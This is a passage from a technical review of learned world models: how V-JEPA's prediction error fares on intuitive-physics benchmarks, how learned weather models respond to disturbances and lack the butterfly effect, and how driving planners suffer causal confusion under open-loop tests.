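4. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the estimate and the target.

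The encoder in step 3 is a slowly updated average of past versions of the first encoder. This helps prevent a trivial solution in which every clip gets the same latent and the error is always zero.

For the test, V-JEPA receives a few frames and predicts the latent of the frames that follow. Surprise at time t is the distance

Sₜ = ‖predicted latent − observed latent‖₁,

which adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. A pair of clips counts as correct if the impossible one has the higher average surprise, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

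As an example with invented numbers, suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then drops. The ball is there and rolls on in the possible clip but has vanished in the impossible one. The latent has three numbers, and the network predicts (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) for the moment when the screen drops. If the possible clip gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), the surprise is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the impossible clip gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), the surprise is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8.

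| Part of the clip | Surprise, possible clip | Surprise, impossible clip |
|---|---|---|
| Ball enters | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ball goes behind the screen | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Screen drops | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ball rolls on, or table stays empty | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The network gets this pair right. But a rolling ball is harder to predict than an empty table, so the possible clip has the higher surprise in the last row. If both clips continued for three more stretches like the last, the average would be 0.43 for the possible clip and 0.40 for the impossible one, and the network would get the pair wrong. Comparing the highest values wouldn't help, since both clips peak at 0.9 when the ball enters. Garrido and colleagues found that averages worked better for comparing pairs and maximums for judging clips one at a time.

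### V-JEPA's scores on simple scenes

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks. IntPhys consists of pairs of simulated clips that match pixel for pixel until one shows an impossible event. GRASP is also simulated and covers more physical principles, while InfLevel-lab uses filmed scenes. The main version of V-JEPA, trained on about two million videos, scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab.

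To compare principles, the researchers trained a smaller version five times on instructional videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks, whose scores are in brackets:

| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence: objects don't appear or vanish | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
| Continuity: objects don't jump from place to place | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | not tested |
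| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | not tested | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Gravity: unsupported objects fall | not tested | 74.9 (55.3) | no clear gain |
| Support: objects on a platform stay up | not tested | 98.1 (58.4) | not tested |

The untrained networks are a useful control because they reveal flaws in the benchmarks. They score 58.4 per cent on support, which suggests that some GRASP pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics. The failures on InfLevel-lab are also partly due to the benchmark. Its solidity and gravity tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA can't retain information from that far back. This limit doesn't explain the solidity result on GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the network handles contact between objects badly because such events are rarer in its training videos.

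The IntPhys result held up on a private test set of 3,600 clips per principle. V-JEPA got less than 0.3 per cent of pairs wrong, while people recruited online got 12.5 to 30 per cent wrong. On the other two benchmarks, the researchers chose the number of opening frames that gave the best score for each principle, so those scores are somewhat inflated.

VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts missing pixels, scored only slightly above the untrained networks. So did two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were asked to pick the clip that broke the laws of physics from each pair. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned latent space is enough to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics, without the built-in "core knowledge" of objects that some psychologists attribute to infants. But V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 were also trained on different data, so the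 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting latents. The language models are also old, and a newer one, Gemini 4 Argon, solved most of FlipTest's real pairs.

### The drop on IntPhys 2

Four months later, several of the same researchers published a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Like the original, it groups its clips in fours. In one example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or goes straight on. The impossible clips are those where the ball goes straight on despite the brick or changes course without one. A network that gives one of the two movements a higher error whether or not the brick is there will therefore get only half the pairs right.

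| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | 70 to 87.5, depending on the principle | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2 is a larger successor that researchers also use to plan robot movements. The main exceptions to the near-chance results were V-JEPA 2's 75 per cent on continuity with a moving camera and the original V-JEPA's 68 per cent on permanence with a moving camera. Bordes and colleagues advise caution about both because the subsets are small, and the figures come from each network's best run. The gap between the networks and people may be larger than the table implies, because people judged one clip at a time, which is harder than comparing two. On single clips,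 the networks were even closer to chance.

Cosmos-Predict1 scored 85.4 per cent on the original IntPhys, although its latent is designed for regenerating images and Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel predictors for that reason. So VideoMAEv2's failure on that benchmark doesn't show that a network needs V-JEPA's kind of latent to do well on it.

Limited memory could explain part of the drop. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, and the clips in IntPhys 2 last about ten. A network that had learned that objects persist would still fail if it no longer had the frames in which the object was visible. But people did worse than V-JEPA on simple scenes and much better on complex ones, which would be surprising if both relied on the same knowledge. Training on video closer to what children see didn't help either. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than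 Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50 per cent.

### A 93.3 per cent score without training on video

Probes have done only a little better than prediction error. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), they reached between 55 and 68 per cent on the four principles in IntPhys 2, for both video generators and encoders such as V-JEPA 2. Probes may work best on layers well before the output, since *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that, on the original IntPhys, the difference between possible and impossible clips becomes readable about a third of the way through the networks and is clearest in the middle.

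The highest score on IntPhys 2 comes from a method with no video training. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.3 per cent, close to the human level, using four networks that process still images. Each network turns every frame into a latent, and a formula measures how unevenly the latent changes from frame to frame. The method classes the clip with the more uneven changes as impossible.

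The researchers call the link between unevenness and physics "purely statistical" and don't claim that the image networks represent physics. If they are right, a network could score above 90 per cent on this benchmark without representing physics. It isn't clear why the method does so well, since the groups of four should cancel out a preference for smoother movement. The formula may respond to how an object's image changes near an obstacle, or to traces left by the way the designers made the impossible clips. A comparison with people's brain activity suggests that the method doesn't track hidden objects. While an object is out of sight, an electrical signal linked to visual memory stays high in people, but the corresponding measure in one of the image networks falls to about zero.

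Tuning a model to the 344 held-out clips is harder because, according to Meta's *Leaderboard*, the company keeps the answers private and submitting predictions is the only way to get a score.

### Whether prediction error tracks the broken law

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on simulated clips of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In both cases, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

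| | Stopping | Falling | Higher average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible | stopping |
| Opening | impossible | possible | stopping |

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both settings. Someone who tested it only with the opening would have concluded that it expects unsupported objects to fall. With the platform, the same response is a mistake because objects should stop there. The researchers also used separate clips to choose a single error level above which a clip would count as impossible. This threshold wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible clips, including every ordinary landing on the platform.

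This was one family of simple scenes testing solidity, on which V-JEPA had never done well. A preference for one movement can't explain the 98 per cent on IntPhys, because the groups of four would have revealed it. But results on filmed events also suggest that error follows movement. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) used videos in which an object impossibly leaves a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's error rose and fell with the amount of movement in the picture, not with how surprising people rated each moment.

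Appearance also affects the error. On another set of videos, Hristov and colleagues found that shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered V-JEPA 2's error, while replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised it. In those tests the encoder had already processed the frames to be predicted, so the results are weaker evidence about the model's error in predicting frames it has not seen.

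*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a smaller network of the same type, which also takes actions as input, makes larger errors when an object suddenly jumps to a new place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared the network's response to such jumps with its response to sudden changes of colour. The jumps produced 2.5 and 1.9 times as much surprise on two tasks but only 1.3 times as much on a third. A change of colour is also unusual, so some response to it is reasonable, but on the third task the error barely distinguishes it from an impossible movement.

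### Where the error occurs

Average surprise covers the whole picture, but the violation may occupy only a small part of it. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and compared the prediction error there with the overall average. For an early version of a small V-JEPA network trained on children's head-camera video, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. That network was right on only 44 per cent of pairs by the overall average and 47 per cent by the local measure, so much of the disagreement could be noise. A network trained on the same children's videos that Su's team used is a stronger example. It got about 80 per cent of continuity pairs right by the overall average but 54 per cent on the marked regions, so most of its apparent success came from prediction errors elsewhere in the picture.

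In one pair, the impossible clip had the higher error at the site of the violation, but the possible clip had the higher error when averaged over the whole picture. Xu and Cai also found pairs in which the possible clip had the higher error even at the marked spot. They suggest, but did not test, that this was caused by a moving object present only in the possible clip, like the rolling ball in the invented example.

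### Whether the network keeps track of a hidden object

Xie and Alanwar replaced the single surprise score with a more specific test of permanence. They hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, had the network predict the latent of the hidden region, and checked whether the prediction was closer to the latent of the same scene with the ball or without it. In one version of the network, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92 per cent of cases just after the ball disappeared, and in none 0.27 seconds later. Some trace of the ball remained, but too little to change the result. When the researchers also hid 90 per cent of the remaining picture, as in training, this version's predictions stayed closer to the scene with the ball for 1.1 seconds, though those of two other versions still stopped doing so almost at once.

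When a box closes over the ball, V-JEPA 2 still encodes the ball, but its predictions mostly don't use that information. A probe could tell what the box contained from the encoder's activity 3.5 seconds after the box closed. After only half a second, the same probe found the ball in just 2 per cent of the predictor's outputs.

This version of V-JEPA 2 nevertheless scored 84.2 per cent on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's tests. After 3,000 further training steps on simulated containers, it almost always predicted that a ball would still be in its box, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3 per cent. But training without containers also raised the score. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the benchmark score doesn't show whether these networks keep track of a hidden object.

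### The same dispute about infants

Critics of the infant experiments have made a similar objection. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the drawbridge experiment without first letting the infants get used to the full swing. The infants looked longer at the 180-degree swing even when there was no box behind the screen. The researchers concluded that infants simply prefer to watch more movement.

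Defenders of the method reply that the original procedure dealt with this. The infants had already watched the full swing until it bored them, so its novelty couldn't explain why they looked longer. Other infants who watched the same swings with no box in the way showed no such preference. Garrido and colleagues accept that such preparation reduces the problem "to some degree". But it also raises another objection, that the preparation creates preferences for what is familiar or new. Su-hua Wang, Renée Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner answered this in 2004 with experiments that had no preparation. Four-month-olds still looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen.

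Psychologists have also looked for more specific measures, much as Xu and Cai did for networks. Xu and Cai cite work by Yeung and colleagues, who found a response in where infants looked that did not show in their total looking time. They also cite Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson, who tracked moment-to-moment changes in infants' pupils.

In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported that 11-month-olds who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it apparently float tended to drop it. A preference for movement would explain longer looking, but not why the infants tested the toy in a way that matched the law it had seemed to break. A network's prediction error is a single number, so we can't tell from it alone which violation, if any, the network detected.

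## Weather models tested with disturbances outside their training

Learned weather models have had their accuracy measured more thoroughly than most learned models, because forecasts can be checked against the real weather within days. Meteorologists also know from theory and physics-based simulations how the atmosphere should respond to a disturbance, such as extra heat in the tropics, so they can test whether a network that forecasts well also responds correctly.

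### How the models learn from past weather

Stations, balloons and satellites measure only parts of the atmosphere. Weather centres fill the gaps with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running a physics-based model and repeatedly correcting it with observations. Most learned weather models train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Their training data therefore reflect the equations of a physics-based model as well as the observations.

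Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, describes the atmosphere by its temperature, humidity, wind and the height of 13 pressure levels, plus four quantities near the surface. With grid points every quarter of a degree, that comes to about 72 million numbers. If x is this list of numbers and N is the network, training teaches N to satisfy

x(t + Δt) ≈ N(x(t)).

Longer forecasts are rollouts, so errors can build up over the steps. Pangu-Weather has four separately trained networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and normally uses the longest step it can to limit this build-up. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes 6-hour steps. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that calculates large-scale air movements with conventional equations and uses a network for clouds and other small-scale processes. Newer models such as GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range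 of possible weather.

### Skill against physics-based forecasts

In 2023 GraphCast beat the best physics-based system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). Weather centres have since put learned models into daily use, including the global model described in *AICON* (2026).

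The measured advantage of learned weather models over physics-based ones depends on how they are compared. Earlier comparisons of Pangu-Weather with the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, started Pangu-Weather from ERA5, which uses observations from up to six hours later than the IFS had available. In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023), who works at ECMWF, gave both models the same starting state. They were about equally accurate for the first three days, and Pangu-Weather was slightly better from day three to day ten. The average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was clearly better than either.

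### Heating and disturbing an average atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started Pangu-Weather from the average weather of many winters or summers, which is smoother than any single day in its training data. Left alone, the network would change this average state x̄, so they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

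With no disturbance, the state x stays at x̄ indefinitely, so any change must come from either an altered starting state or f, a constant push added at each step. The researchers expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training required signals to travel at limited speeds, as they do in the real atmosphere.

| Disturbance | Pangu-Weather's response |
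|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C a day in the tropics around Indonesia | Winds converge along the equator near the heating, and waves spread slowly to higher latitudes |
| A winter trough of low pressure east of Japan | A chain of storms develops and moves east; in summer conditions the storms are much weaker |
| A 100-metre dip in the height of one pressure level, with no wind | Air flows towards the dip, then turns until it circles it |
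| A weak low-pressure system in the tropical Atlantic | It grows into a hurricane only if it starts more than about 5 hPa deep |

All four responses agree with theory and earlier simulations. The windless dip is a particularly hard test because such dips are rare in real weather outside the tropics. Low pressure should draw the air in, while the Earth's rotation turns it to the right in the northern hemisphere, until the two effects balance (geostrophic balance) and the wind blows around the dip. In Pangu-Weather, the wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, turning clockwise throughout, and was nearly in balance after six hours. At the equator, where the turning effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

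As a control in the hurricane experiment, Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero, and a low that had previously intensified died away rapidly. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, but Pangu-Weather has no variable for the heat this releases. It may have learned only that lows in dry air don't develop, but it applied that association correctly to a case that was very unlikely to be in its training data.

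Hakim and Masanam describe the agreement as qualitative. They chose the experiments themselves and did not repeat them in a physics-based model, so the results don't show whether the storms grew at the right speed or to the right size.

### Finding the changes that matter most

Researchers can also work backwards from the outcome. Because a learned model is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the forecast. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that Vonich and Hakim used this method with GraphCast to find corrections to the ERA5 reanalysis that reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86 per cent. The corrections may fix mistakes in ERA5, but they may also compensate for mistakes in GraphCast. Running the corrected starting states in a physics-based model would help distinguish the two.

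*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used a learned model to find the initial changes that would most alter a cyclone's track. It reports that changes with a particular spatial structure grow in physics-based models too. This is some evidence that the learned model captured something about cyclones that does not depend on its own quirks.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to a starting state that would turn one storm into another. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their differentiable model, a slightly different starting state sent it west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. No observation can confirm that such a storm is possible, so the result depends on the model's reliability.

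### Missing detail and weak vertical motion

A model can respond realistically to large disturbances and still produce unrealistic small-scale weather. Bonavita measured the variation in Pangu-Weather's forecasts at each wavelength and found too little below about 500 to 700 kilometres, although the model's grid points are only about 28 kilometres apart. The forecasts also became smoother the further ahead they went, especially in the first 24 hours.

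The lost detail includes much of the air movement that produces rain. Wind in geostrophic balance blows along lines of equal pressure and causes little rising or sinking. Air rises mainly where the wind departs from this balance and converges. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts these departures were too weak, even relative to the balanced wind, and they weakened further as the forecasts progressed. Bonavita inferred the vertical motion from the horizontal winds and found it about 40 per cent weaker over three days in September 2023 than in physics-based forecasts at ERA5's resolution.

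This is compatible with Hakim and Masanam's result. Pangu-Weather moves towards geostrophic balance as it should, but its ordinary forecasts contain too little of the unbalanced wind. The consequences are easiest to see in severe storms. In July 2023, Typhoon Doksuri reached a central pressure of 944 hPa. Five and a half days ahead, the IFS had predicted 957 hPa and Pangu-Weather 986 hPa, a much weaker storm.

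*PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) found that GraphCast also loses fine detail over five to ten days, whereas FuXi, another learned model, generates too much of it, possibly as artificial noise. NeuralGCM, which keeps conventional equations for large-scale flow, stayed stable.

### Whether tiny errors grow fast enough

All chaotic systems magnify small errors. In the atmosphere, tiny errors also grow extremely fast in storm clouds, then spread to larger scales until they affect the weather everywhere. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it implies that better measurements cannot extend forecasts beyond a certain limit.

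To see why, let D₀ be the initial error, D* the error at which a forecast becomes useless and τ the time errors take to double. If τ is constant, a forecast lasts for

T = τ log₂(D*/D₀).

The butterfly effect limits how far ahead weather can be forecast because smaller errors double faster, so each halving of the initial error adds less time than the one before. If errors of every size doubled in a day, each halving would add another day, and forecasts could in principle extend indefinitely.

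Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that one learned model, Pangu-Weather, lacked this rapid early growth. For a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they tested six learned models against ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each model from five almost identical starting states, which differed by 0.1 per cent of the usual uncertainty in weather measurements. They then measured how far the forecast winds diverged, using

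difference kinetic energy = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds and the variance is taken across the five forecasts.

In the most detailed version of ICON, this quantity grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, it grew slowly from the start. If Pangu-Weather and Aurora were right, the weather would have no fixed limit of predictability. In ICON, the limit is 12 to 13 days by the threshold the researchers chose.

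GraphCast initially looked better because its errors grew rapidly at first and its predictability limit was about 15 days. But its errors didn't grow where rain was falling. Selz and Craig traced the growth to numerical noise, probably caused by the lower precision that these models use on graphics processors. On an ordinary processor, GraphCast produced less noise, and the rapid growth in NeuralGCM and another model, FourCastNet, disappeared. A test of growth speed alone would therefore have counted the effect of rounding errors as realistic error growth.

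With larger initial errors, like those in today's forecasts, the learned models behaved much more realistically. After about 48 hours, errors in all of them grew at roughly the same rate as in ICON. This helps explain how Pangu-Weather can respond sensibly to Hakim and Masanam's disturbances and still fail this test. A trough hundreds of kilometres wide depends on large-scale dynamics that ERA5 represents well, but the fastest-growing errors begin in individual clouds, which are smaller than ERA5's grid spacing.

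### Cyclones withheld from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation to extreme weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers created such events by training versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 with some cyclones removed:

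1. One set of versions trained on all the data.
2. Another trained without the dates on which cyclones of Category 3 to 5 occurred anywhere, so the strongest cyclones it saw were Category 2.
3. Others trained without such cyclones in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific.

They then tested all the versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so a standard skill score would not have distinguished them. But the networks trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. As with the simulated balls in generated videos, the networks predicted well within their training range but not beyond it.

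Networks trained on strong cyclones in one ocean showed some ability to forecast them in the other, so they had learned something about strong cyclones that wasn't tied to a particular place. The networks failed when they had to extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

Recent models can forecast strong cyclones well when their training data include comparable storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested the ensemble models GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 cyclones. The two operational models improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. This is consistent with Sun's result, because their training data still included strong cyclones. However, the intensities of their storms stayed close to those in ERA5, even after further training on more detailed ECMWF data.

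### What the loss function explains

A common defence of the early models is that their forecasts are smooth because training rewards smoothness. The network is trained to minimise a loss function, which measures each forecast's error. GraphCast and many others use mean squared error, which penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the forecast puts it and again where it occurs.

Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 40 hPa at one of two equally likely places. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one place is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 40 hPa at both places, so its expected squared error is 800. A forecast of a 20 hPa drop at both places always has a squared error of 400. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict two half-strength storms, although this will never occur. Pangu-Weather uses absolute error, which favours the median instead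 of the mean. With three equally likely places, the median forecast for each would be no storm.

Probabilistic training offers a way round this. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which several of the new ensemble models use, compares a whole set of forecasts with the outcome y:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent forecasts from the same model. Lower is better. The second term rewards a model for producing different forecasts when the outcome is uncertain.

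| Forecast | Squared error of one forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always a full storm at the first place | 800 | 20 |
| Always half a storm at both places | 400 | 20 |
| A full storm at either place, chosen at random each time | 800 | 10 |

The score doesn't guarantee that forecasts are spatially coherent, because the formula treats each place separately. An ensemble that put full storms at both places half the time and at neither place the other half would also score 10. FourCastNet 3 therefore adds a second version of the score that compares patterns at different wavelengths.

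### What probabilistic training fixes

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran five-day, 50-member ensembles from four learned models, starting on 26 June 2021. GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 produced realistic amounts of energy at small scales, so probabilistic training can largely remove the excessive smoothness.

The movement of energy between scales was less realistic. In the atmosphere, energy tends to pass from smaller to larger scales. In ECMWF's ensemble, small-scale energy fell over the five days, as Chen and colleagues expected. It built up in GenCast and AIFS-ENS and changed little overall in FourCastNet 3. Among the learned models, only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM showed the expected decline, but it had too little small-scale energy to begin with. Chen and colleagues measured the energy at each scale but did not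 track its movement between scales. NeuralGCM filters out small-scale motion to stay stable, so the filter may have removed some of the energy that appeared to move to larger scales. The results come from a single starting date.

A better loss function doesn't restore the butterfly effect either. In Selz and Craig's test, GenCast had the most realistic small-scale energy of the learned models, but its early errors grew only weakly, and that growth again came from noise. Smoothness can't fully explain the missing butterfly effect, because a coarse version of ICON, about as smooth as most of the learned models, still showed it.

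Selz and Craig blame the training data. The error in each reanalysis state is about a thousand times as large as their test disturbances, so a network cannot learn from reanalysis how such tiny differences grow. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame the data, but for leaving out the smallest and fastest motions.

The test used Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. All the networks had the same architecture and squared-error loss, and only their training data differed. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data showed rapid error growth like that of Lorenz 96 itself, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. This is good evidence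 that squared error doesn't by itself remove the butterfly effect. Because the data contained no measurement errors, it also shows that missing detail alone can remove it.

The researchers found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The version with 1-hour steps showed faster error growth, which the researchers call "butterfly-like", but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, and errors in the network can build up with each run. It also produced more small-scale variation than physics allows, and its errors did not consistently grow fastest where it was raining.

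### What follows for forecasting, climate research and understanding

Forecasters can mostly ignore the lack of a butterfly effect in learned models for now. Selz and colleagues estimated in earlier work that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only when initial uncertainties fall to about a tenth of their current size. It may matter sooner in particular situations, such as severe storms over North America or hurricanes that turn into mid-latitude storms. The withheld-cyclone test raises a more immediate concern, since a learned model could miss a record-breaking storm despite an excellent average score. Forecasters therefore have a reason to keep running physics-based models alongside learned ones. Learned models also still depend on physics-based models for training data and starting states.

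Climate scientists have more reason for caution because they study conditions absent from the record. A warmer world may produce storms stronger than any in ERA5, and the small-scale processes missing from the training data could affect how the climate responds. Learned models could also mislead research on the limits of forecasting. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that the limit lies well beyond ICON's 12 to 13 days, but a model without the butterfly effect would probably overestimate it. Hakim and Masanam propose using learned models to try out many ideas quickly, then checking the most promising with physics-based simulations, which would catch many such errors.

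Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the networks learn how the atmosphere works or only how weather unfolds. A network that learned only the sequence of events could predict it backwards as easily as forwards. The real atmosphere constantly loses energy to friction and mixing, so calculating its past from its present should quickly fail. Yet a network they trained on ERA5 to predict the past remained useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for an identical network that predicted the future, so it had learned a smoother, more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

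The responses to heating, humidity and unbalanced winds show that Pangu-Weather has learned more than typical sequences of weather maps. It seems to have learned a good approximation to large-scale dynamics, with the average effects of smaller processes built in. As with the orbit networks, the version closest to the underlying physics doesn't necessarily predict best. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare this to how many physics-based models leave out sound waves to save computing time. But they point out that sound waves have little effect on the weather, whereas the small, fast motions missing from ERA5 have a large effect.

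## Driving models and how other road users react

A car's movements change what the drivers around it do, so a model that engineers use to choose or test a car's actions has to predict how other people will react to those actions. But each recording of traffic shows only how people reacted to what the car actually did.

### Forecasting paths and generating camera views

Learned models of traffic do two main tasks. In motion forecasting, a network receives a map and the recent positions of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and predicts their paths over the next few seconds. In video prediction, a driving world model receives recent camera frames and a path for the ego vehicle (the car whose actions the engineers choose or vary), and generates video of what that car's camera will see.

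The usual score for a predicted path is its average displacement error (ADE). If p̂ₜ is the predicted position at time step t and pₜ is the true one, then over T steps

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖.

A forecast that is wrong by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres after one, two and three seconds has an average displacement error (ADE) of 1 metre. Its final displacement error (FDE), the error at the last step, is 1.5 metres. Since a car at a junction may turn or go straight on, forecasting networks often produce several paths. minADE is the ADE of the most accurate path, so a network can get a good minADE with one accurate path and five implausible ones.

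Researchers also often score planners, the networks that choose the ego vehicle's path, by how far the chosen path is from the one a human driver took.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Many planners learn by imitation, predicting a human driver's actions from what the driver could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

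Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds in every 20, and a network predicts the driver's action ten times a second. The rule "brake if the brake light was on a moment ago" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it gets 198 of every 200 predictions right. If a network that has learned this rule drives the car, the brake light is off at the start, so the network never brakes.

To test this effect, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert players of simple video games. Some of the networks saw an extra number on the screen that showed the player's previous action. In Pong, these networks predicted the expert's held-out actions better than networks without the number, but scored worse when they played the game. The researchers also cite another team's driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared planners with and without a record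 of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The Pong result is better evidence of causal confusion than the driving result because only the previous action was added. In the driving experiment, past positions contain useful information as well as clues to the driver's last action, and the numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely.

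More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, so de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then either run it with different subsets to see which lead to the highest rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Both methods are interventions, and they would show that the brake light has no effect on when the expert brakes.

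### Planners that score well without a camera

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a fixed recording. For planners, according to the review *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023), this means measuring how far the planned positions are from the human driver's. The planner never moves the car, so the brake light in the recording always comes from the human driver's braking. A planner that brakes whenever the brake light is on would therefore pass the test.

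Two papers showed that a planner can do well on such a test without camera or lidar data. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), researchers at Baidu built a small network that received only the car's own past path, speed and similar readings. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, it planned about as well as methods that used cameras, and its average distance from the human path was about 20 per cent lower. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) matched the best published results with a planner that used only the car's current state, without its past path. Among the camera-based planners, only those that also fed this state into their planning stage did as well.

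The second paper attributes the result partly to an imbalance in the nuScenes recordings. Most of the driving is steady, so a car's speed and direction are usually enough to predict its position three seconds later. If a driver moving at 10 metres per second speeds up by 0.2 metres per second every second, a planner that assumes constant speed is wrong by only 0.9 metres after three seconds. If a child runs into the road in one recording out of a thousand, and a planner without a camera misses the correct path by 10 metres, that failure adds only one centimetre to the average error.

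These results show that a good open-loop score on nuScenes is no evidence that a planner used the camera, although the camera-based planners may have used it.

### Forecasts that change when irrelevant cars disappear

Deleting a road user that doesn't influence a car shouldn't change where that car goes. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, used this idea to test forecasting networks on recordings from Waymo's cars. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that influenced the Waymo car. The researchers treated a road user as causal if any of the five had marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of the road users in a scene counted as causal. They then deleted all the others and compared the networks' forecasts of the Waymo car's path before and after.

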